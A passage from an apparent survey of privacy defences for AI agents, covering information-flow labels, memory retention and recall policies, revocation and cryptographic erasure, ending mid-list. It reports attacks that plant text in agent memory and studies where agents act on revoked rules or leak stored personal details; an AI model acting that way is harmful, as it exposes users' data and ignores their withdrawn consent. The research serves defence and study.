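Labels accumulate because combining data adds labels and ordinary processing doesn't remove them. In GAAP, a model has to see some results before it can revise its plan, and the labels on those results then apply to every call in the new plan. If the model has seen six private items, a message to a new recipient could raise six questions, even if the message only says "running late". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

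Stanley and colleagues report that this did not happen in their experiments. Results were very different for SPA, a similar system that checks a complete plan before running any of it. Girrens and Wang found that label checks stopped about 53% of SPA's runs and cut its success rate on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks also reduced successful attacks from four in 949 attempts (0.4%) to zero.

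Separating trust labels from privacy labels helps reconcile the two findings. SPA's plans failed mostly because they fed untrusted data into tools that require trusted data, as when an agent pays an invoice that arrived by email. GAAP tracks only privacy. SPA also ends the task when a check fails, while GAAP asks the user, and on AgentDojo the researchers had answered "yes" to every question. A label that spreads too far therefore causes an extra question in GAAP but a failed task in SPA. Twenty tasks without a problem are also too few to show how GAAP would behave after a year of handling someone's mail and shopping.

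Several methods can slow the spread. FIDES keeps results hidden until the planning model needs them. Researchers have also tried identifying which inputs influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone, so that it needs fewer labels. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, keeps its labels broad but adds a checker that compares an outgoing message with every record the labels point to. The checker can look for paraphrases and coded references, and returns only "safe" or "blocked" so that an explanation cannot leak anything. Letting such a checker override a broad label can allow harmless messages through, but the guarantee then depends on the checker's accuracy.

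### Where GAAP depends on people

GAAP cannot detect some errors in annotations. If the airline's annotation wrongly stated that a confirmation never includes the passport number, GAAP would leave the passport number's label off the confirmation, and the user would see a question about the confirmation alone. For services without annotations, GAAP treats any data sent to the service as possibly present in its replies, which is safer but produces more questions. Stanley and colleagues hope an open-source community will write and check annotations. They say an annotation takes minutes to write, but they do not measure how often annotations are wrong or how quickly they go out of date when a service changes.

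An annotation also determines what a permission covers. If a marketplace's annotation names the marketplace as the recipient, one "yes" to sharing a home address covers every buyer. If it names each buyer, GAAP prompts the user again for each one. Robb would have been better off with the second version, but GAAP still could not have taken into account whether he was at home, because its permissions pair an item with a party and cannot include a purpose or a condition.

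Users also have to change how they write prompts. GAAP treats the prompt as public, so if the seller types "pickup at 14 Elm Street", it won't protect the address. The seller has to write "pickup at my home address" and let the interpreter look it up. People who are used to chatting with an assistant will probably forget to do this. Stanley and colleagues suggest either labeling the whole prompt or removing private data from it with software that users would then have to trust. The system they tested does neither.

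The disclosure log has a similar gap. If the user gives the airline a passport number through its website, the log has no record of it. GAAP would still ask before sending the airline's confirmation to a friend, but could not warn that it might contain the number.

Even with perfect annotations and careful prompts, GAAP protects only confidentiality. An attacker's instructions could still make the agent book the wrong flight or delete a file, as long as this disclosed only what the user had permitted. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that tracks trust, but this would cause some plans to be rejected again, as in SPA's results.

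### Leaks that build up over steps and sessions

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leakage, where several releases together reveal something, and inference across sessions, where someone deduces a fact that the agent never stated. They rate it as still emerging, and their ratings assume someone who is curious but does not attack.

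If the agent merges a street name from one source with travel dates from another, the result carries the labels of both sources, and a recipient needs permission for both. Any conclusion the agent draws from labelled data also carries that data's labels. Checking each source separately could not determine which permissions the merged data or the conclusion requires.

Labels don't stop a recipient from combining details that were sent separately. Suppose the seller has allowed a buyer to have the street and, separately, the week the seller will be away. The agent sends the street on Monday and the dates on Tuesday. Both messages are allowed, but together they tell the buyer when the house will be empty. Two recipients who each received one message could learn the same thing by sharing them. A label also doesn't list what an outsider might work out from permitted data, such as an illness from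 a series of calendar entries.

Whether labels last beyond one session depends on the system. The survey refers to inference across sessions in one place and within a single session in another. CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA keep labels only within a single session. They would miss the example in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), where an agent saves a confidential financial forecast and uses it three days later in an operations report. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry and signs it, so that nobody can change it without detection. SPA stores labels with its results, and GAAP relies on its log.

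There is little evidence that this works over time. Girrens and Wang turned the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded against SPA with label checks, but only 0.3% succeeded without them. They also acknowledge that their attack hardly tests data that lies dormant until a later request. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent through databases, tools, memory and other agents under a single privacy policy.

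GAAP's log shows that the patient buyer already has the street address before the agent sends the travel dates. A defence would need that information, but GAAP uses the log only to label data that comes back. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also examine the full history of an agent's actions. A rule could then withhold travel dates from anyone who has the address, but someone would first have to realise that the two are dangerous together.

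## Deciding what memory stores and recalls

An agent's memory store largely determines what the agent can disclose in later tasks. A permission layer can control both whether an item is stored and whether a stored item is later added to the context window for the current task.

Suppose a user planning a week's meals with an assistant mentions an insulin schedule. The user may be happy for the assistant to store it, since next week's plan will need it too. A month later, the same user asks for help with a loan application. The assistant still has permission to store the schedule, but using it in the application would disclose a medical condition to a bank. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a benchmark, CIMemories, that labels each stored detail separately for each task. For a loan application, for example, it labels income as necessary and medical history as inappropriate.

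A person who lets an assistant use a piece of information hasn't necessarily agreed to let it store that information. Someone who asks about a rash, for example, wants the assistant to use that detail in its answer but may not want it to keep a record afterward.

Nobody can decide when a fact is stored whether it should be recalled later, because the later task does not exist yet. A participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what happens to disability disclosures in conversational AI, said "I can't define" in advance when a fact should apply. Participants accepted the recall of an old disclosure if it was relevant to the current task, and more readily if the assistant said where it came from. But relevance may not be enough. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests cases where an assistant has legitimately stored a sensitive fact that bears on the user's question, but nothing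 in the current message gives it reason to mention that fact.

### Storage that nobody requested

Commercial assistants often store personal details without being asked. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created accounts for two invented people and used them to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. In one set of conversations, the invented users disclosed personal facts while asking for help, without using words such as "remember". The assistants still stored many kinds of personal detail, including health and family relationships.

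In another set, the users pasted in text that happened to contain such words, as a forwarded email or a page of notes might. Copilot then stored 25% more personal and sensitive details, and Claude stored 15% more. A storage checkpoint therefore has to distinguish a user's own request from words in a document the user wants summarised. Jarin and colleagues also let Gemini send email, and it disclosed stored details to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

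### The two checkpoints in HEAMS

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) argue that the memory system, rather than the agents that use it, should govern a user's stored information. The information outlasts any one agent. Several agents may also share a store, and if they governed it, it would be only as safe as the least careful of them. An agent directed to finish a task will also use whatever information helps it do so.

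They built a governance layer that fits around a memory system, and tested it on their own prototype, MilaMem. It works in five steps:

1. A new entry arrives, such as one turn of a conversation.
2. The layer checks the entry against the retention policies. Under the policy "Do not retain the user's health information", it drops an entry about a medication schedule.
3. MilaMem stores the entries that pass, in their original wording.
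4. When the agent needs information, MilaMem searches the store and retrieves up to ten candidates.
5. The layer checks each candidate against the recall policies, taking the current query into account, and either passes it to the agent or withholds it. A withheld entry stays in the store.

The layer can enforce a policy in three ways. Fixed rules can match an entry's content or metadata. A language model can interpret a policy written in ordinary language. A hybrid uses the model to verify the rules' matches and to judge the entries that no rule matches. All the published experiments used a model alone.

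The layer has only two outcomes at each checkpoint. Agentao's procedure can also return "ask", but HEAMS does not yet test policies that require the user's approval. The layer also has to store or drop each entry as a whole. If the user writes "I inject insulin at eight, so book my meetings after nine", a ban on health information also removes the meeting preference, while allowing the entry gives the agent both. Goel and colleagues suggest that a later version could redact part of an entry or make it less specific.

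### Wrongly kept and wrongly dropped

To test retention, Goel and colleagues wrote 96 one-sentence facts on twelve subjects, and twelve policies that each banned one subject. They tested every fact under every policy, so each fact was forbidden under one policy and permitted under the other eleven. This design shows whether the model follows the user's rule or avoids subjects that sound sensitive.

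| Subject of the fact | Wrongly kept | Wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 of 8 | 44 of 88 |
| Government ID | 1 of 8 | 62 of 88 |
| Legal matters | 2 of 8 | 27 of 88 |
| Finance | 1 of 8 | 16 of 88 |
| Preferences | 3 of 8 | 0 of 88 |
| Travel | 2 of 8 | 0 of 88 |
| Work | 0 of 8 | 0 of 88 |
| All twelve subjects | 15 of 96 | 164 of 1,056 |

Without the layer, MilaMem kept everything. With it, MilaMem kept about one in six of the forbidden facts and lost about the same share of the permitted ones. The losses were concentrated in sensitive subjects. The model dropped health facts half the time under policies that banned something else, so a user whose only rule was about another subject could still lose the insulin schedule. All twelve policies produced errors, even though each fact was a single short sentence on one subject, and ordinary conversation would probably be harder.

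The recall experiment used 729 requests to write an email or chat message. For each request, the memory store held some details that were appropriate to share and some that were not. The recall policy let sensitive information through only if the task clearly needed it and the recipient was appropriate.

| Set-up | Helpful messages | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
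| No memory | 33.9% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 94.8% | 71.7% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 74.9% | 57.6% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the recall policy | 70.1% | 31.8% | 46.0% |

HippoRAG 2, a published memory system, produced the largest share of helpful messages but also leaked the most. On the combined score in the last column, having no memory beat all five memory systems that ran without a policy. Only MilaMem with the recall policy scored higher, and the policy lowered its helpfulness by 4.8 points. On healthcare tasks, the policy reduced the share of messages with a leak from 61.5% to 28.0% and the share of helpful messages from 86.7% to 79.0%.

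About a third of the helpful messages still leaked something. GPT-4o mini both decided what to withhold and judged the results, and Goel and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. They ran each set-up once and wrote the recall policy themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the layer would follow a recall rule written by a user.

The checkpoints also protect against text an attacker has planted in memory. In 360 such attacks, MilaMem's answers were free of the attacker's influence 40.0% of the time without policies, 85.0% with a retention policy, 82.2% with a recall policy and 88.6% with both. These figures may overstate the protection, because the policies were developed using examples from the same benchmark.

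### Filtering parts of a memory

*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested whether splitting entries helps at recall. One example is the memory "The user has bought and self-custodied bitcoin since 2013." It could justify a more advanced answer to "How do I buy bitcoin?", but it does not show that bitcoin would be a good investment now, and it is irrelevant to a question about a CV.

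In their design, a model describes each retrieved memory, including whether it is a preference, a belief or a fact and whom it concerns. Ordinary code then uses these descriptions to decide what the agent may see and for which purpose. One version assesses each memory as a whole, while another splits memories first, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a separate factual claim. Each row of the table covers 300 questions.

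| Failure | All retrieved memories included | Filtering whole entries | Filtering split entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored preference distorted a factual answer | 45.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| The agent applied a preference where it did not belong | 33.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| A stored claim overrode the evidence provided | 91.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| The agent failed to use an appropriate preference | 14.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

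Splitting entries gave slightly better results than whole-entry filtering in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The whole-entry version could also mark which part of a mixed entry was usable, which may have narrowed the gap.

Both versions reduced harmful uses of memory but also made the agent miss more of the useful ones. Before the experiment, Liu and Ding had set two targets for the split version. It should reduce overall failures by at least 10 points and lower accuracy by no more than 3 points on any task. It missed both targets, as failures fell by 8.8 points and accuracy on the personalisation task fell by 6.0.

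Their results also suggest that withholding a doubtful memory works better than including it with a warning. When a stored claim contradicted the evidence, the agent was misled at least 82% of the time under every form of labelling they tried, and never when it had no memory. In a separate experiment, 42.5% of answers used a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life, even though each memory came with a note on how far it should influence the answer. Leaving out low-scoring memories reduced this to 25.0%.

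### MemArchitect and the competition for context

Suresh Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, are concerned mainly with outdated and irrelevant memories. The context window has limited room, and their software makes memories compete for it. When a question arrives, MemArchitect classifies it, retrieves candidate memories and gives each a score:

Score = *Sim* × *R*^λ × (1 + β*U*)

*Sim* measures how closely the memory matches the question, and *U* measures how useful the memory has been in earlier answers. *R* estimates how well a person would still remember the item, using a formula from flashcard software. The type of question sets λ and β. For a factual question λ is 0, so age does not matter, while for a reasoning question λ is 1 and older memories score lower. A second model then discards irrelevant candidates, and the best of the rest fill the available space. Afterwards, MemArchitect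 raises the scores of the memories that contributed to the answer.

A clean-up process runs when the system is idle. If the stored text has become repetitive, it deletes memories with *R* below 0.3 and summarises those between 0.3 and 0.7. The formula is

*R*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (19/9)(*t*/*S*))

where *t* is the time since the memory was last used and *S* is its stability, which grows with use. With a stability of 30 days, *R* falls below 0.3 after about 33 days. A note about a penicillin allergy that nobody had needed for five weeks could therefore disappear, although the score treats facts as timeless. Frequency of use is a poor guide to what a health record should keep.

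Suresh Kumar and colleagues claim that governed memory outperforms raw memory. They compared MemArchitect with two other systems on questions about long conversations.

| Type of question | SimpleMem | MemArchitect, same model | MemOS | MemArchitect, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 79.4% | 95.0% | 74.0% | 53.2% |
| Several facts combined | 66.7% | 95.8% | 36.0% | 40.1% |
| Time | 56.1% | 95.3% | 72.0% | 27.1% |
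| Open domain | 67.1% | 93.1% | 45.0% | 56.3% |

These results do not establish the claim. SimpleMem compresses conversations and MemOS has its own system for managing memories, so neither comparison is with raw memory. The reported average gain of 7.45 points comes from pooling the two comparisons, which used different models. MemArchitect's average is about 12.6 points lower than that of MemOS. Suresh Kumar and colleagues attribute the large loss on questions about time to the deletion of details mentioned only once.

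MemArchitect's own scores also differ greatly between the comparisons. It correctly answered 95.3% of the questions about time with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 27.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model. In each comparison, the model that wrote the answers also graded them, so differences in grading may explain much of the gap.

HEAMS includes a set-up closer to raw memory, which puts as much of the recent history as will fit into the context window. This set-up scored 93.8% on the same set of conversations, ahead of MilaMem's 81.6%. On LongMemEval, which has longer histories, it scored 51.0% and MilaMem scored 73.2%. Selecting memories seems to help once the history no longer fits in the context window. MemArchitect offers little evidence about privacy, because its protections against planted text and leftover summaries are still only planned.

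### Deciding in advance what not to store

Retention policies need categories, and companies or laws usually supply them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, started from users' regrets instead. They surveyed 146 people in the United States who had told an AI assistant something and later wished it would forget. The participants described 179 incidents, and the researchers sorted these by the kind of information involved. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents. The result was 15 categories:

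- identifying details
- health
- finances
- legal and administrative proceedings
- career-sensitive information
- sexual and intimate bodily matters
- romantic relationships
- family
- tensions in other relationships
- emotional vulnerability
- negative self-image
- traumatic events
- stigmatised activities
- cultural and ethnic background
- ideological beliefs

A filter for names, numbers and diagnoses would miss several of these. The boundaries also depend on consequences. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for a new job while still employed. The list does not show how common each concern is, because everyone in the survey had already wanted something forgotten.

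Xu and colleagues argue that a system should follow a rule set in advance against storing such information, rather than remove it later. A detail's usefulness for one answer is no reason to keep it. People often cannot protect themselves at the time because they need help, are distressed or are half asleep. A temporary chat protects them only if they choose it before they start. Removing information afterwards is also unreliable. When the researchers asked 15 people to deal with information they did not want remembered, only three found the memory controls unaided. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and some of them were unsure whether it had. Unwanted storage is also harder to repair than a failure to store something, because users can repeat what the system missed but cannot be sure of undoing what it stored.

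The researchers built this rule into a prototype called FENCE. The user chooses once which categories to protect, with all 15 selected at the start. A model on the user's side of the system checks each message, and if it detects a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. The assistant can still use the information within that conversation. By default, FENCE also deletes the conversation after 24 hours, but the user can keep it, with or without adding it to memory.

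In a test on 1,300 messages, the model that FENCE uses found 81.7% of the category labels that people had assigned, and 68.2% of the labels it gave were correct. A larger commercial model found 94.4%, but its labels were correct no more often. FENCE would therefore miss some sensitive conversations and exclude a fair number of harmless ones.

The same 15 people found FENCE more usable, more trustworthy and easier to understand than ordinary memory controls, but it did not clearly reduce their mental effort. Xu and colleagues also report that participants did not feel the protection took away useful capabilities. But a one-hour session with an invented scenario could hardly reveal such a loss, which would appear weeks later when the assistant had forgotten something useful.

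Participants identified problems with the rule itself. Excluding a long-running conversation because of one sensitive passage could discard months of useful context. A novelist might want an assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. Someone who bans health information may still want it to remember an allergy. Only four of the 15 participants chose to protect every category.

### Conclusions the user never stated

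A rule about what users say may not cover what a system concludes from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna et al., 2026) distinguishes memories, which are facts extracted from a user's messages, from inferences, which are conclusions that go beyond those messages. A model can infer a user's role at work, relationship with their manager and state of health from a request for help writing a sick-leave email. A system could drop the statement "I woke up with a fever again" and still keep the inference "may have an ongoing health problem".

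A memory system can also infer sensitive information entirely from permitted entries. Suppose a user asks for low-carbohydrate recipes, a cooled travel case and the airport rules on needles. A retention policy that checks one entry at a time might treat these as facts about cooking, shopping and travel, although together they suggest diabetes. Some memory systems run background processes that draw such conclusions from stored facts. The HEAMS layer has no policy for that step, although a recall policy could later withhold the conclusion.

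When FENCE excludes a whole conversation, it also keeps out any conclusion drawn from that conversation alone, but it cannot prevent conclusions drawn from several ordinary conversations. To prevent those, a system would have to check each new conclusion as if it were a new entry and record which messages it came from. Information-flow labels could carry that record.

People do not necessarily want every inference blocked. Monteiro and colleagues generated inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed them 215. Participants reacted with curiosity more often than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences were wrong or distorted, while others were accurate but participants wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants were generally comfortable with the assistant's provider using inferences, but much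 less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. Some wanted an inference removed, while others only wanted to limit who could use it. The study is too small to show how common each preference is, but a single "memory" setting would not satisfy all of these preferences.

### Personalisation or storing little by default

The case for memory is strong when a task depends on the user's past. On LongMemEval, MilaMem answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 6.8% without memory. In Liu and Ding's tests, accuracy on personalised tasks fell to 1.0% when the agent had no memory. Without memory, users would have to explain their diet, family and projects every time.

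Memory helped much less with self-contained tasks. On a set of mathematics, science and programming tasks in HEAMS, no memory system beat the version without memory by more than 1.4 points. On factual questions, memory could reduce accuracy. Liu and Ding's agent answered 75.3% correctly without memory but 56.2% with every retrieved memory included, because it adjusted its answers to fit the user's stored preferences. Filtering the memories raised accuracy to 75.9%.

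Recall policies are not reliable enough for a system to store a great deal and release it sparingly. With the recall policy in HEAMS, nearly a third of messages still leaked. A withheld entry also remains in the store, where an intruder could find it or a later change of policy could release it. Data that was never stored carries neither risk, which favours a default of not storing the kinds of information people regret sharing. Ordinary preferences and work projects can stay available. *PersistBench* (2026) proposes a recall checkpoint, called a contextual firewall, that would ask the user for clarification when a memory's relevance is unclear. This would restore the missing "ask", but also the risk of approval fatigue.

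Not storing a fact can do more harm than making the user repeat it. An assistant that hasn't kept a record of a peanut allergy may suggest a dangerous recipe to a user who assumes it knows. A rule such as "store no health information except allergies" requires the assistant to split mixed entries and recognise the exception every time. In the HEAMS test, the model wrongly dropped half of the permitted health facts even under rules with no exceptions.

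## Withdrawing permission and deleting stored data

Suppose the user who mentioned an insulin schedule while planning meals later tells the assistant, "Forget my health information." The assistant replies "Done." Depending on the system, that could mean any of these:

| What the system does | Can the agent still use the fact? | Can someone who obtains the stored files still read it? |
|---|---|---|
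| Stops collecting new health data | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the record from the user's screen or from ordinary search | Possibly, by another route | Yes |
| Marks the record invalid | Yes, unless something enforces the mark | Yes |
| Erases the record only | Yes, from summaries and other derived copies | Often, from derived copies, backups or leftover disk space |
| Erases the record and every derived copy, including backups | Only if other records imply it | No |

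Disconnecting a health tool does only what the first row describes, and a recall policy like the one in HEAMS only hides a record. Each of these can be the right response. For example, someone may want a hidden record back in a month, and a company may need to show which rule applied on a past date. They become a problem when a user expects the data to be erased and it isn't.

### Marked invalid but still in use

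Many memory systems handle a change with soft revocation, which means keeping the old record but marking it invalid. This preserves history for audits and prevents data loss from mistaken updates, but it protects people only if something checks the mark before the record reaches the agent.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested how models act when an agent's memory holds both an old rule and the rule that replaced it. They stored such pairs in five memory systems that developers build into agents: Graphiti, Zep (which shares Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release. In others, it let an agent send personal data to outside vendors or read full card numbers aloud. The researchers then asked an ordinary question on the subject and gave the retrieved records to a model, which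 had to choose between a safe action and the unsafe one that the old rule permitted. Each configuration had 810 trials, ten for every pairing of nine scenarios with nine models.

They split the result into two factors:

unsafe-action rate = exposure rate × unsafe rate given exposure

The exposure rate is the share of cases in which ordinary retrieval returned the revoked record. It depends on the memory system, while the other factor depends on the model. Multiplying the two gives the full rate only if agents never choose the unsafe action without seeing the old rule. Agents never chose it in the 2,430 trials with no revoked record present.

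When the researchers entered the records directly, with the old one already marked where the system allowed it, two configurations returned revoked records: Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter for expired records switched off.

- Graphiti: 100% × 44.2% = 44.2% (358 of 810 trials)
- mem0, filter off: 100% × 42.1% = 42.1% (341 of 810)
- mem0, default settings: exposure of 0%, so a rate of 0%

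Agents in the two exposed configurations took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The comparison between the two mem0 results is the most informative, because the data and models were the same and only one setting changed.

| Defence | Graphiti | mem0, filter off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
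| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 19.0% | 17.2% | 18.1% |
| Filter at the store, which withholds marked records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction did little because the model received only the text of each record, without its date or status, and so could not determine which of two conflicting rules was current. The revoked rule also came first in the search results every time. One model, Gemma 3, did slightly worse with the instruction than without it. The output filter's 18.1% overstates how well it would work in ordinary use, because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked rules, which it would not normally have.

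The 43.1% is an average over very different cases. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where the model's instructions contained no rule against it, and in 12.9% of trials where they contained one. Most of the failures in the second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups used different scenarios, so the gap does not measure how much such a rule helps. Rates by model ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the more capable models had no clear advantage. The rate in another application could be much higher or lower.

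Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default, a broader claim than their findings support. By default, mem0 withheld every record marked as expired. When the researchers entered the records directly, langmem and cognee deleted the old rule, so they had nothing to return. In their conclusion, the researchers write more carefully that no system enforces revocation in every case.

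That conclusion rests on a harder test, in which the researchers supplied plain text contradicting the old rule and left each system to detect the conflict. Zep marked the old rule in six of nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. The other three systems never marked it and kept both rules. Zep doesn't pass its marks on to the application, however, so a developer cannot filter by them. Most people would change their minds this way, by telling the assistant something new in conversation and relying on it to identify the outdated record.

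### A guard that compares the records

Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory system and checks the search results. It first withholds any record visibly marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that share many words but conflict, for example because they contain opposite words or different amounts, and withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the order of search results as a clue to age. On one system it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

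Where marks were visible, the guard matched the store filter's perfect result because both read the same mark. The guard's comparison step helped when the systems had to detect the change themselves. In the two mem0 configurations, 5 and 24 of 810 trials ended in an unsafe action with the store filter, and none did with the guard. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only modestly, from 364 to 315, because Zep splits one rule across several records and marks only some of them.

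The guard could do harm on the other systems. Compared with no defence, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53 on cognee and from 81 to 83 on Graphiti, because the guard also reacted to conflicts unrelated to the revoked rule. Across all six configurations in this harder test, it withheld 22 of 132 current records. A developer whose memory system exposes reliable marks would do better to filter by those and use the comparison as a fallback.

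Even a filter that removes every revoked rule can miss records of decisions based on those rules. In a further experiment on Graphiti, an agent followed the old rule and the researchers saved its decision as an ordinary record. The store filter removed the old rule as before, but the next agent read the saved decision and chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. Two agents later, the rate was 83.1%. When the researchers sent decisions through Graphiti's normal intake instead, the system discarded most of them, and the rates were 7.5% to 12.8%.

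Adding a reviewer did not help either. When one agent had acted on the old rule, a reviewing agent that ran its own search of the same store also chose the unsafe action in 341 of 354 runs. With the filter applied to every agent's searches, neither agent chose the unsafe action.

All but one of these records were superseded organisational policies, and the exception was a stored instruction to grant access. Applying the results to a person's withdrawn consent is therefore an inference. The same problem should arise if a store returns "may share health data with the insurer" without its revocation mark, since the model can't detect that the user has withdrawn permission. The percentages may differ, though, and the guard might help less, because a user who presses "revoke" may leave no newer record for it to compare with the old one.

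### One deleted door code

A filter also leaves the data in the store. Erasure should remove it, but by then there may be many copies. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200 and later asks it to forget the message. By that time the code may be in all of these places:

- **The original database.** Deleting a row usually frees its space without overwriting it, so the text stays on the disk for a while.
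- **A fact and a summary.** The assistant wrote both on the evening Alice sent the message.
- **A profile entry.** The assistant wrote it a week later from the summary, without looking at the original message.
- **The search index.** It holds a numerical encoding of the text.
- **A history log.** Ameur and colleagues found that when mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into its history table.
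- **Last night's backup.**
- **Work in progress.** Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, add the plans, working summaries and cached state of an agent that is still running.
- **Outside recipients.** If the assistant has sent the code to a cleaner, no change to the memory store will affect the cleaner's copy.

Alice can at least change the lock. Nobody can do the equivalent for a diagnosis.

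Deleting every copy of a fact may not be enough, because someone can infer it from other messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) includes a conversation with GPT-4.1-nano in which the user removes the two messages that reveal their location, but someone could still work it out from two later messages.

Ameur and colleagues measured how much survives deletion by planting invented secrets in long conversations and having models write memories from those conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched everything that remained, as a thief with all the files and current keys could. The smaller model in the table has 1.5 billion parameters and the larger has 7 billion.

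| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, smaller model | Secrets recovered, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 | 70 of 71 |
| Separate key for each record, destroyed on deletion | 22 of 35 | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra, tracing likely sources | 3 of 35 | 13 of 71 |
| LinEra, tracing everything the model saw | 0 of 35 | 0 of 71 |

The secrets counted as "recovered" include those for which a memory revealed only the topic, such as the fact that Alice had a new door code. With separate keys, the exact secret was readable for 14 of the 35 and 60 of the 71. The larger model copied more secrets word for word, so its better notes made deletion harder.

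### Making the copies unreadable

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, doesn't search for copies. It encrypts every memory with a key that depends on the keys of whatever the memory came from:

key(summary) = *H*(key(message 1), key(message 2), …, *r*)

Here *H* is a one-way function and *r* is a value specific to the summary, calculated from a master key. To forget message 1, LinEra alters the master key so that it can still produce every message's key except message 1's. The summary's key then becomes impossible to calculate, and so does the profile entry's key, which depends on it. The encrypted text may stay on the disk and in backups, but nobody can read it as long as no backup contains the master key from before the deletion.

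LinEra has to determine which messages a summary came from. The version that leaked nothing counts every message in the model's context window when it wrote the summary. Information-flow control uses the same cautious rule for labels, and the drawback is similar here: deleting one message also deletes summaries that didn't use it but were written while it was in the context window. If users delete a share *p* of all messages, a summary with *f* source messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When users delete 1% of messages, a summary with four source messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one with a hundred has a 37% chance.

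The experimental results were close to this prediction. With the larger model, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote facts from four messages at a time. Lin and colleagues report that an answer-quality score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the facts. Having the model rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages brought the summary score back to 27.9, but required another model call for each affected session.

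A developer who expects deletion requests therefore has good reason to keep summaries short and local from the start. However, short extracts can preserve more secrets word for word. The larger model copied 68 of the 71 secrets exactly when it worked from four messages, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions. Without LinEra's key structure, short extracts would make a leak after deletion more likely.

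Ameur and colleagues list three things that no storage scheme can remove: knowledge in the model's own weights, information that other messages repeat, and copies that left the system before the deletion request. LinEra also does not encrypt its record of which memories came from which messages, so a thief could see that a deleted message had existed and how many memories came from it, though not what it said.

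### Verified forgetting

A user can't check any of this by asking the agent whether it has forgotten. The agent may not retrieve the fact for that question and retrieve it for the next. Lin and colleagues define verified forgetting as a limit on what someone can still recover:

Pr[*Expose*(*q*, *F*(*M*)) = 1] ≤ ε

*M* is the memory, *F* is the deletion, and *q* is a probe, or one attempt to recover the item. *Expose* equals 1 if the attempt succeeds. Before testing, the evaluator chooses the limit ε, the kinds of probe and the level of access. The evaluator must show that the same probes could recover the item before the deletion, because otherwise a system that had never stored it would pass.

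A finite test can only estimate this probability. If 300 randomly chosen probes all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. The result also depends heavily on the mix of probes. Suppose 99 out of 100 probes are questions to the agent, which always fail, and one reads last night's backup, which always works. The success rate is 1%, so the system passes at ε = 0.01 even though anyone with the backup can read the secret. A useful test would report each route separately, as Ameur and colleagues did for readable records, raw files, the search index and mentions of the topic.

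Restoring an old snapshot can also undo a deletion. If Alice deletes the code on Tuesday and the system crashes on Wednesday, restoring Monday's snapshot will bring the code back. Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to match the snapshot with all later deletions and permission changes applied. The system therefore has to keep a list of deletions outside the snapshot, which should identify the deleted items without repeating their contents. Lin and colleagues also suggest running the same probes before deletion, after it, and after a restoration.

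### SuperLocalMemory's erasure receipt

In June 2026, Lahjouji and Colaco reported that none of the mechanisms in their survey deletes or revokes data that an agent has already written to its memory or to an index. Their finding applies to the research they surveyed, not to every product. Two months earlier, *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) had described an open memory system that runs on the user's own computer and has a "forget" command with cryptographic verification, presented as its way of meeting the European right to erasure. Still, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance when they classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory in *Always-On Agents*. Researchers had concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up.

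Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, published in August, describe the erasure process in detail. To delete a fact, the system:

1. records that each of three stores (a word index, a record of when facts were valid, and data about the numerical encodings) must erase it;
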